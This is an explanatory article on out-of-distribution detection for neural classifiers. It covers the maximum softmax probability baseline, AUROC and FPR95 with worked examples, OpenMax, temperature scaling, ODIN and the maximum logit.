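# Maximum softmax probability and other classifier-based scores for out-of-distribution detection, and why they rely on extrapolation

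## Classifiers, unfamiliar inputs and the detection task

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model differs in kind from the model's training data. The task matters most for classifiers, which assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes. A program that labels photographs of food will eventually receive a selfie, and one that distinguishes types of skin lesion will receive pictures of healthy skin. Neither program can reject an input. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) note in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that neural networks always produce a prediction, sometimes a confident one, even for nonsensical inputs. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and flags OOD inputs so that a person or a fallback system can deal with them.

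The simplest check uses the classifier's own confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed flagging an input when the largest probability the classifier gives to any class, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), falls below a threshold. Researchers still compare newer detectors against this method. How well the MSP identifies unfamiliar inputs depends on how the classifier computes it and how training affects it.

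*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, that is shown an aeroplane. The probabilities of "cat" and "dog" add to one for every input, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "neither". An even split could serve as a warning, but if the aeroplane shares some of the visual features that separate cats from dogs, the output can be 95% cat.

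### From an input to class probabilities

A neural network transforms its input in layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The activations of the last hidden layer, called the features, are the network's final summary of the input. For each class, the output layer computes a weighted sum of the features, called the logit, which can be negative or far larger than one. Two images with identical features therefore get identical logits, however different their pixels are.

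The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit, which makes every number positive, and divides by the sum, which makes them add to one. Writing zₖ for the logit of class k:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and horses gives a photograph the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for horse, so the MSP is 0.665.

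Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. It is quite sensitive to those differences because exponentials grow fast. Raising the cat logit from 2 to 5 increases the probability of cat from 0.665 to 0.976. This is partly why Hendrycks and Gimpel did not expect evenly spread outputs on unfamiliar inputs, although the MSP did tend to be lower on those inputs in their experiments.

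### Cross-entropy training

Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise a loss, which for classifiers is nearly always the cross-entropy. For a single example, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the photograph above does show a cat, the loss is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41. If it shows a horse, the loss is 2.41. The training loss is the average over all N labelled examples:

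L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to class y for input x.

This loss is the reason for treating the outputs as probabilities. If a batch of photographs is so blurry that nobody could tell one from another, and 70% show cats and 30% show dogs, a network that outputs q for cat on all of them has an average loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). The loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at q = 0.9. Its lowest possible value, 0.611, is at q = 0.7, the true share of cats. The same reasoning applies to every kind of input in the training distribution. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) restate the standard result that the expected cross-entropy is lowest if and only if the network recovers the true conditional distribution p(y|x).

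"Expected" here means averaged over the distribution that produced the training data. The cat-dog distribution contains no aeroplanes, so the network's outputs for them don't affect the average. When Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026) prove the same property for a related loss in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, they explicitly define the classifier only on the support, the region of input space where the training distribution puts probability. The network's output for an aeroplane therefore depends on extrapolation, which is the basis of the main objection to confidence-based detectors.

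Real networks fall short of the ideal the result describes, even on the support. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and found that its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy.

A classifier of this kind is a discriminative model. It estimates p(y|x), the probability of each class given the input, but not p(x), how likely the input itself is. A density model does estimate p(x). Because a density must integrate to one over all possible inputs, raising it in one region requires lowering it elsewhere.

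### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

Much of machine learning assumes that the inputs a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detectors, defines OOD more formally. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if it puts its probability where the training distribution puts almost none. For a classifier trained on pictures of animals, pictures of cars are OOD.

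Inputs can depart from the training data in two ways. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that was absent from training, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier trained only on animals. Under covariate shift, the class is known but looks different, such as a cat in a pencil drawing. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. A system trained without bicycles needs to detect that a bicycle belongs to a new category. A system trained on daytime images may perform worse at night even if every category it encounters was in its training data.

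Both kinds of shift take an input out of the training distribution, but the field mostly reserves the word "OOD" for semantic shift, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues report in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). This is because a good classifier should still label a blurry picture of a dog as a dog, and a detector that rejected the picture would discard a correct answer. Yang and colleagues mention medical imaging as an exception, since designers there may want a model to refuse any image that deviates from its training data.

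The semantic criterion is also hard to apply to real pictures. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random images from each of twelve test sets that researchers had used as OOD data for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In Places, a set of scenes, 59.5% of the sampled images showed something from those classes. Its hayfields, for instance, fall under the ImageNet class "hay", so the benchmark counted it as a mistake when a detector correctly accepted one.

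Researchers also grade OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the training classes. For a classifier of dog breeds, a wolf would be near OOD and an aeroplane far OOD. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues count other photographs of specific objects as near, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far. Others separate near from far by the type of shift. In *COOkeD* (2025), near-OOD data differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD data also look different. ImageNet's classes are too diverse for an obvious ranking, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them, and "near" in ImageNet results therefore partly means "difficult for existing detectors".

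### A score and a threshold

A detector consists of a score S(x), which is a single number computed for the input, such as the MSP, and a threshold λ. It accepts the input as ID if S(x) is at or above λ and flags it as OOD otherwise. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) states the rule in this form. Other papers, including *OpenOOD v1.5*, give high scores to OOD inputs instead. Reversing the sign of the score converts between the two conventions. From here on, a high score always means the input looks in-distribution.

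The threshold normally comes from ID data alone, because nobody knows in advance which outliers will turn up. The usual procedure is to score held-out ID inputs and set λ so that the detector accepts 95% of them. For two ImageNet networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues examined, this put the threshold at an MSP of 38%, so an image can pass even when the classifier gives most of its probability to classes other than the one it picks.

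Choosing λ this way fixes the false alarm rate at about 5%, but not the rate of missed outliers, which depends on what the outliers are. A designer who has example outliers could use them to tune the threshold, but Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, warn against using the same ones for the final test. They also object to evaluations that change the threshold from one OOD test set to the next, since a deployed system must use a single threshold.

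### AUROC and FPR95

Accuracy is a poor way to compare detectors. If 99% of inputs are in-distribution, a detector that accepts every input is 99% accurate but detects no out-of-distribution inputs. Most papers report two other metrics.

The first is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold falls, and the area under it equals this chance.

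The other number is FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

Both are easy to work out by hand on a small set. Suppose the classifier for cats, dogs and horses receives five ID photographs and five OOD photographs, and the OOD photographs score 0.88, 0.71, 0.62, 0.45 and 0.40. The table lists each ID score and the number of OOD scores it exceeds.

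| ID score | OOD scores below it |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 |
| 0.96 | 5 |
| 0.91 | 5 |
| 0.84 | 4 |
| 0.58 | 2 |

Five ID and five OOD inputs make 25 ID-OOD pairs. The ID input has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 84%. FPR95 requires accepting at least 95% of the ID inputs, which here means all five, so the threshold is 0.58. Three of the five OOD scores (0.88, 0.71 and 0.62) are also above this threshold, so FPR95 is 60%.

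Most of that 60% is due to one ID photograph, which scored 0.58. If the detector were allowed to reject it and accept only the other four, the threshold would rise to 0.84 and only one outlier would be accepted. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID inputs, while the AUROC averages over all of them.

FPR95 is defined in two ways. Some authors treat OOD as the positive class and report the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the outliers. In the toy set, catching all five outliers requires a threshold just above 0.88, which rejects two of the five ID photographs, so FPR95 is 40% instead of 60%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points to studies that cite one another but switch between the two versions without explanation. AUROC avoids this problem because swapping the positive class and reversing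 the scores leaves it unchanged.

A detector can have a respectable AUROC and a high FPR95 on real data too. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, which refines the MSP, on a network trained on CIFAR-10. With photographs of house numbers as the outliers, the AUROC was 89.9%, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN also accepted 50.9% of the house numbers. It accepted only 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, which are more similar to those in CIFAR-10, so outliers that differ more from the training data are not always easier to detect.

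Neither measure reflects how rare outliers are in practice. Suppose a detector with the toy set's FPR95 of 60% receives 1,000 ID inputs and 10 OOD ones. It will flag about 50 of the ID inputs and 4 of the OOD ones, so 4 of the 54 flagged pictures will be outliers. The other 6 outliers will pass undetected, labelled as cats, dogs or horses.

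## The maximum softmax probability baseline

The MSP of an input x is the largest of the K probabilities that the softmax gives for it:

S(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x)

The detector runs the input through the trained network, applies the softmax to the logits, and compares the largest probability, which is that of the predicted class, with the threshold λ.

Computing the score requires no retraining or example outliers, and it adds almost no computation to classifying the input. With K classes, the score can't fall below 1/K, because the largest of K probabilities that add to one can't be smaller than their average. The minimum is 0.333 for the classifier of cats, dogs and horses, and 0.01 for a CIFAR-100 classifier.

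The MSP ignores how the remaining probability is spread, so outputs of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 get the same score as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried scoring the whole output by its distance from an even split across the classes, and found that the results correlated highly with those of the MSP.

### Earlier thresholds and OpenMax

Thresholding a classifier's confidence is much older than deep learning. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, trace it to C. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern recognition. Thresholding was also familiar in open-set recognition, the task of labelling images from known classes and rejecting the rest.

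In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) argued against relying on a threshold on the output probability, though they described it as the natural approach. In their view, it rejects uncertain predictions, which is different from rejecting unknown classes. It would catch unknown classes if images of them always got low probabilities, but they found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs did. They also pointed to "fooling images", patterns that researchers generate to get a near-certain classification and that people usually can't recognise as anything. Raising the largest logit always raises the MSP, however unusual the other logits are, so a high MSP doesn't guarantee that an input is near the training data.

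Their alternative, OpenMax, replaces the final softmax. For each class, it first averages the logits of the correctly classified training images to get a typical pattern. Pictures of hammerhead sharks, for example, tend to raise the logits for other sharks and for whales. OpenMax then measures how far the training images lie from their class average and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances. For a new input, it compares the logits with the averages for the leading classes. The more extreme the distance from a class's average, the more of that class's logit it transfers to an extra class called "unknown". A softmax over all the classes, including "unknown", gives the final probabilities.

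Suppose a picture gets logits of 5, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse, so its MSP is 0.976. In a simplified version that adjusts only the top class, OpenMax might move 80% of the cat logit to "unknown" if the distance is extreme enough. The logits become 1, 1 and 0, with 4 for "unknown", which then has a probability of 0.895, so OpenMax rejects the picture. OpenMax also keeps the older rule of rejecting any input whose largest final probability is below a threshold.

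Bendale and Boult tested both methods on AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet. They used 50,000 images from the training classes, 15,000 from categories that ImageNet's organisers had dropped, and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than the network with no rejection, and 3,450 more than the softmax with its best threshold. Thresholding the softmax therefore achieved about two thirds of OpenMax's improvement.

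OpenMax's advantage over the MSP is less clear when the test contains no fooling images. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods under the same protocol, and the MSP had the higher AUROC on near-OOD inputs in all four of their benchmarks. On CIFAR-100, for example, it scored 80.3% against OpenMax's 76.4%. Results on far-OOD inputs were mixed, with OpenMax's largest lead on ImageNet, where it scored 89.3% against 85.2%.

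### The 2016 experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel made the threshold rule a standard baseline. They set two tasks. In error detection, the score has to separate test inputs the classifier labels correctly from those it gets wrong. In OOD detection, it has to separate the classifier's own test set from inputs from elsewhere, usually another dataset. For both tasks, they computed the MSP of every input and reported the AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold.

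Hendrycks and Gimpel advised later researchers to compare a new detector with the MSP of their own classifier instead of copying the 2016 numbers, since networks would change. *VOLTA* (2026) still describes the MSP as the simplest and most widely used baseline, and *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists it beside newer scores, with AUROCs between 76% and 82% for CIFAR-100 against six sets of outliers.

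The MSP detected misclassified images with an AUROC of 97% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. The classifiers were still far too confident when they were wrong. Their mean MSP on misclassified images was 80% for CIFAR-10 and 66% for CIFAR-100.

The AUROC makes the baseline look better than it is here because errors are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of the flagged inputs are errors as the threshold varies. For CIFAR-10 it was 43%, far better than the 5% expected from guessing, but anyone trying to find most of the errors would still get many false alarms.

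The table gives a selection of the OOD results. The last column is the average confidence of the classifier on the outliers.

| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean MSP on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN (photographs of scenes) | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST | Handwritten characters | 96% | 86% |
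| MNIST | Printed characters | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
| 40 news subjects | 12 other subjects | 95% | 47% |
| Newswire | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newswire | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

The weakest results come from text. A classifier trained to sort posts from 15 online discussion groups by topic detected posts from five other groups with an AUROC of only 75%. The equivalent test on news stories gave 95%, so new topics aren't always this hard to detect.

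The newswire rows come from a program that labels each word with its part of speech. Its AUROC for distinguishing newswire from weblogs was 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and its mean confidence on the weblogs was 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that the weblogs were unusually close to the training data. The weblogs are also a case of covariate shift. A noun in a blog post is still a noun, so a confident label may well be correct.

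Two experiments on speech show more directly that the MSP detects OOD inputs better when the classifier makes more errors on them. Both used recordings with background noise, such as a restaurant or a train, as the OOD inputs. For a recogniser whose errors more than doubled when the noise was added, the AUROC was 98% or higher for every kind of noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel then tested a different network, whose error rate was almost the same on noisy recordings (30.4%) as on clean ones (29.7%). Its AUROC for the same kinds of noise ranged from 68% to 94%.

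An additional network could still detect the noise, reaching between 95% and 100%. It used the classifier's internal activations and had been trained on recordings with other kinds of artificial distortion. The noise barely affected the classifier's answers, so the classifier's confidence reflected little of the change.

### Ranking and calibration

An MNIST classifier assigns an average confidence of 91% to its predictions on Gaussian noise images, even though none of them shows a digit. Its maximum softmax probability still distinguishes these images from real digits with an AUROC of 90%.

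A classifier's confidence can be poorly calibrated and still be useful for detection. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. A detector only needs ID inputs to score higher than OOD inputs. If the classifier is 99% confident on most real digits, then 91% confidence on an OOD input is comparatively low.

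In this small example, every outlier gets a confidence above 85%. The "rescaled" columns show the same scores raised to the 20th power.

| ID score | Rescaled | OOD score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.97 | 0.544 |
| 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.92 | 0.189 |
| 0.995 | 0.905 | 0.90 | 0.122 |
| 0.99 | 0.818 | 0.88 | 0.078 |
| 0.93 | 0.234 | 0.86 | 0.049 |

The four highest ID scores are above all five OOD scores, and the lowest ID score is above four of them. The ID score is therefore higher in 24 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 96%, even though the mean confidence on the outliers is 91%. A threshold of 0.5 would accept every outlier, but raising it to 0.93 would exclude all but one of them and still accept all the ID inputs.

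Rescaling reduces the mean score of the outliers from 91% to 20%, which looks like a much more sensible response to unfamiliar inputs. But the order of the ten scores is the same as before, so the AUROC is still 96%. With the threshold moved to 0.234, the detector makes exactly the same decisions. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives the general proof: a strictly increasing function preserves the result of every pairwise comparison, and the AUROC is just an average of those comparisons. (Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, acts on the logits instead and can change the order when there are more than two classes.)

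Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't distinguish its correct answers from its mistakes. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) calls the two properties fully orthogonal.

When a classifier is miscalibrated, users can't choose a suitable threshold from the probabilities alone. If it were calibrated, a user who wanted at most 5% of its answers to be wrong could accept only those with an MSP above 95%. Without calibration, the user needs data to find out how often answers with a given score are wrong.

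Plaut and colleagues measured both properties in 14 large language models (LLMs) tuned for chat, using the MSP of the token each model chose as its answer to a multiple-choice question. The models were consistently overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated, but their MSPs were better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Across models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC for detecting errors was 0.83, and the most accurate model, GPT-4 Turbo, had an average AUROC of 86%.

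The ranking was useful for deciding when a model should abstain. Plaut and colleagues used 20 labelled questions to set a threshold for each model, below which it abstained. With one point for a correct answer, none for abstaining and minus two for a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per hundred questions. These results concern errors on ordinary questions, not OOD detection.

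### Why softmax outputs are rarely uniform

When the input is noise, a digit classifier seldom assigns a probability of 10% to each digit, partly because the exponentials in the softmax magnify small differences between logits. Hendrycks and Gimpel add that the softmax is a smooth approximation of a function that outputs 1 for the largest logit and 0 for all the others, so it tends to favour one class.

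An even split requires all the logits to be equal. Suppose that nine of a classifier's ten logits are equal and the remaining one is larger by g. The MSP is then exp(g) / (exp(g) + 9), which grows quickly with g:

| Lead g | MSP |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.98 |

The MNIST classifier's 91% confidence on noise requires the largest logit to exceed the other nine by only about 4.5. Cross-entropy training encourages large gaps like this on the training data, because the loss on a correctly classified example keeps falling as the gap grows. The loss has no term that pushes the logits to be equal on noise.

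This explains why confidence is high on unfamiliar inputs once some logit has a modest lead, but not why that lead is usually smaller than on familiar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel found this pattern experimentally and didn't offer a theory of it.

### What the test sets left out

Most of the image tests in 2016 used outliers that differed from the training data in almost every respect, such as scenes or random noise for CIFAR-10. Ahmed and Courville (2019) objected in *Detecting semantic anomalies* that low-level image statistics are enough to tell such datasets apart, and showed that trivial methods did reasonably well on the usual benchmarks. Even datasets of similar objects can differ in how their creators collected and processed the pictures. A high AUROC might therefore reflect sensitivity to these differences rather than an ability to recognise new kinds of object.

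To remove them, Ahmed and Courville trained classifiers on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and used the tenth as the outlier, repeating this for each class. They measured average precision, a version of the area under the precision-recall curve, with outliers as the positive class. Guessing would give about 10%, since one test image in ten is an outlier. The MSP averaged 34.9%. It did best when deer were the outliers (49.1%) and worst when cars were (14.1%), even though the classifiers labelled about 96% of the images from their own nine classes correctly.

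Detection was even harder when the classes were more alike. With six kinds of spider as the classes and one of them left out of training, the MSP's average precision was 21.2%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. These figures aren't directly comparable with the AUROCs from 2016, but they are far from near-perfect detection.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) came to a similar conclusion in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*. When they redesigned the benchmarks around what the images show instead of which dataset they come from, existing detectors performed much worse.

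The early tests also omitted some or all inputs designed to deceive the classifier. Hendrycks and Gimpel left these to a separate paper. Bendale and Boult included fooling images but excluded adversarial ones, which are ordinary pictures with nearly invisible changes that make a network misclassify them. They reasoned that the result would depend mostly on which adversarial images they generated.

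Some of the weakness on new classes came from the classifiers rather than the score. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, kept the MSP and improved only the training, for example by using more epochs and more varied distortions of the training images. The AUROC rose from a previously published 57.7% to 82.7% on a test with 20 known classes from Tiny ImageNet and 180 unknown ones, and from 67.7% to 90.1% on a test with six known CIFAR-10 classes and four unknown ones. Across the standard open-set benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC on the unknown ones was 0.95.

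Ahmed and Courville had cautioned that higher accuracy isn't sufficient. Hiding a random patch near the centre of each training image raised their CIFAR-10 accuracy from 96.0% to 96.3%, but average precision fell from 34.9% to 34.4%. That drop is within the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence of harm, but the extra accuracy didn't help. Training the network to also predict how far an image had been rotated raised accuracy to 96.8% and average precision to 40.2%. Ahmed and Courville suggest that predicting rotation pushes a network to learn the shape of whole objects, whereas a network can often classify its own test set well from texture or background alone.

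## Temperature, maximum logit and energy

A detector can compute other scores from the logits that produce the MSP, including the temperature-scaled MSP, entropy, the maximum logit and the energy score. These all work on a trained classifier and take almost no extra time to compute, but they can differ in which of two inputs they rank as more familiar.

Suppose the classifier for cats, dogs and horses gives picture A the logits 6, 1 and 1, and picture B the logits 12, 9 and 1. The MSP is 0.987 for A and 0.953 for B, so A looks more in-distribution. Several of the other scores reverse this order.

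### Temperature for calibration

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

pₖ(x; T) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Raising T moves the probabilities closer together, and they approach 1/K as T grows without limit. As T falls towards zero, the probability of the top class approaches 1. The predicted class stays the same at every temperature, because dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the logits. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a prediction.

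To correct overconfidence, Guo and colleagues kept the trained network fixed and chose the temperature T that gave the lowest cross-entropy on held-out ID data. Suppose a two-class classifier assigns 95% confidence to its prediction on every input but is right on only 80% of them. The logits differ by ln 19, or 2.94, and a confidence of 80% requires a difference of ln 4, or 1.39. The best T is therefore 2.94/1.39, or about 2.1.

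Adjusting the temperature alone works surprisingly well. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues measured an average gap of 16.5% between confidence and accuracy, and temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3%. Corrections with many parameters often did worse because they overfitted the held-out data.

Fitting T is easy if the classifier makes at least one mistake on the held-out data. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if it makes none, lowering T always reduces the loss, so the fit pushes T towards zero and confidence towards 100%. With a small held-out set, this can make an overconfident classifier even more overconfident.

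Temperature scaling also assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. A T that corrects the average confidence on photographs of cats and dogs may not correct it on photographs of aeroplanes. In many common networks, no fixed T can prevent high confidence on inputs very far from the training data.

### Temperature for detection

In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced ODIN, a detector that combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input. They tried temperatures of up to 1,000, at which a ten-class classifier gives nearly every class a probability close to 10%. These probabilities are useless as estimates of accuracy, but detection depends only on how they rank inputs.

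To see what determines the order, note that exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T when T is much larger than the logits. Writing z̄ for the mean of the K logits, the MSP becomes:

MSP ≈ (1 + max z/T) / (K(1 + z̄/T)) ≈ (1/K)(1 + (max z − z̄)/T)

K and T are the same for every input, so the ranking depends on how far the largest logit is above the mean. That difference is 3.33 for picture A and 4.67 for picture B, so B ranks first at a high temperature.

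At low temperatures a different quantity takes over. The exact MSP at temperature T satisfies:

1/MSP = 1 + Σ exp(−(max z − zₖ)/T)

The sum runs over every class except the top one. As T falls to zero, all its terms shrink, but the term for the second-largest logit shrinks most slowly and soon outweighs the rest. The score then ranks inputs by the gap between their top two logits, which is 5 for A and 3 for B.

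| T | MSP of A (6, 1, 1) | MSP of B (12, 9, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.987 | 0.953 |
| 2 | 0.859 | 0.815 |
| 5 | 0.576 | 0.603 |
| 1,000 | 0.3344 | 0.3349 |

The order switches at a temperature of about 3.3.

With two classes, temperature can't change how the MSP ranks inputs. The sum has a single term, so the MSP is 1/(1 + exp(−gap/T)), which increases with the gap between the two logits at every T. Temperature scaling therefore doesn't change the AUROC of a cat-dog classifier.

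We can't tell from the algebra which order is better, because that depends on which picture is the outlier. Liang and colleagues based their argument on logits they observed. A CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog had a high logit for dog, a fairly high one for cat, and much lower ones for car and truck. A Tiny ImageNet image also had one large logit, but its other logits were close together. In general, among images with the same average gap between the top logit and the others, the individual gaps varied more for in-distribution images than for out-of-distribution ones.

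That variation lowers the MSP at ordinary temperatures, because a runner-up like "cat" takes probability from "dog". Its effect fades as T rises, so the score then depends mainly on the average lead, which tends to be larger for ID images. Picture B has the same pattern as the dog photograph, and picture A has the same pattern as the outlier. Liang and colleagues found that detection improved with temperature but changed little above T = 100, which is consistent with the approximation.

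### ODIN's input perturbation

ODIN's other step changes the image slightly before scoring it. The detector first runs the image through the network and computes the gradient of the log of its score, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel. It then moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

Here S(x; T) is the MSP at temperature T. The detector runs the altered image x̃ through the network and compares its score with the threshold. Adversarial attacks use the same calculation to lower the probability of the correct class. ODIN needs no label because it always raises the score of the class the network already predicts.

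This raises the score of every image, so it can only help if some scores rise more than others. For small ε, the log of the score increases by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries. Suppose two images have the same score, ε is 0.001, and the sums are 300 and 100. Their log scores then rise by about 0.3 and 0.1, which leaves them about 0.2 apart.

Liang and colleagues found that the sum tended to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for most of their outliers, even among images with equal scores. They observed this empirically and didn't derive it from how networks train. The approximation becomes inaccurate if ε is too large, and detection then gets worse.

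In the original results for a DenseNet (a type of image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10, with crops of Tiny ImageNet pictures as the outliers, FPR95 fell from 34.7% with the MSP to 4.3% with ODIN. For a Wide ResNet, FPR95 fell less, from 38.9% to 23.4%.

ODIN helped much less when the outliers were new classes from the same source. When Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as outliers, ODIN lowered FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

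The comparison with the MSP also favoured ODIN. For each set of outliers, Liang and colleagues used 1,000 held-out images to choose among ten temperatures and 21 values of ε, then tested on other images from the same set. In deployment, nobody could sample the outliers in advance. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of outliers for tuning seemed unimportant, but Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2022) excluded ODIN from the comparisons in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* because of this tuning.

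### Generalized ODIN

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) tried to remove the need for example outliers in *Generalized ODIN*. When testing the original ODIN, they fixed T at 1,000 because its performance levels off at high temperatures. They tried six values of ε and kept the one that gave the highest total score on held-out ID images. They reasoned that a perturbation that greatly raises ID scores should be enough to separate them from OOD scores. This gives one ε for all outliers, whereas the original procedure gave a separate one for each test set.

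They also replaced the fixed temperature with one that the network learns for each input. The idea comes from writing out the assumption behind a classifier's output, which is that the input is ID:

p(y | ID, x) = p(y, ID | x) / p(ID | x)

For a picture of an aeroplane, the probability that it is ID and shows a cat might be 0.09, and the probability that it is ID might be 0.1. Both are low, but their ratio is 0.9, so the classifier's confidence in "cat" is 90%.

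Hsu and colleagues built a network with the same structure. It computes each logit as hₖ(x)/g(x), where hₖ measures how well the features match class k and g is a number between 0 and 1 that all classes share. After training, the detector uses either the largest hₖ or g as its score.

The loss depends only on the ratio, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that g behaves like the probability of being ID. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to learn the two parts without example outliers, and that their design only encourages the split. In their experiments, the design did significantly better than ODIN, and sometimes better than a method tuned on outliers. Unlike ODIN, it can't be applied to an existing classifier, because it requires training one with a new output layer.

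### Entropy and the maximum logit

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the classes:

H(x) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy H(x) is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when the classes share it equally. Detectors use −H(x) as the score. Unlike the MSP, this score distinguishes outputs of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 (entropy 0.67) from outputs of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 (entropy 0.95), and ranks the second input as less familiar. It ranks pictures A and B in the same order as the MSP, with scores of −0.08 and −0.19. *VOLTA* lists a more recent variant, the generalised entropy score (GEN), among detectors that need only the softmax outputs.

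The maximum logit skips the softmax entirely:

S(x) = maxₖ zₖ

The maximum logit is 6 for picture A and 12 for picture B, so it ranks B first. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues proposed it for classifiers with many similar classes. If five breeds of terrier tie for the largest logit, none can get a probability above 20%, even though the picture is plainly of a terrier. A low MSP may then mean only that the exact class is hard to determine. The maximum logit doesn't fall just because other logits are also high.

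Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues tested this on networks trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 22,000 classes. The outliers were photographs of species absent from those classes, in ten groups such as fungi and fish. For one of the three networks, the average AUROC was 54.6% with the MSP and 63.2% with the maximum logit, which is still fairly weak. The other two networks improved by similar amounts. The maximum logit did better on nearly all the groups, although the MSP did slightly better on mammals for two of the networks.

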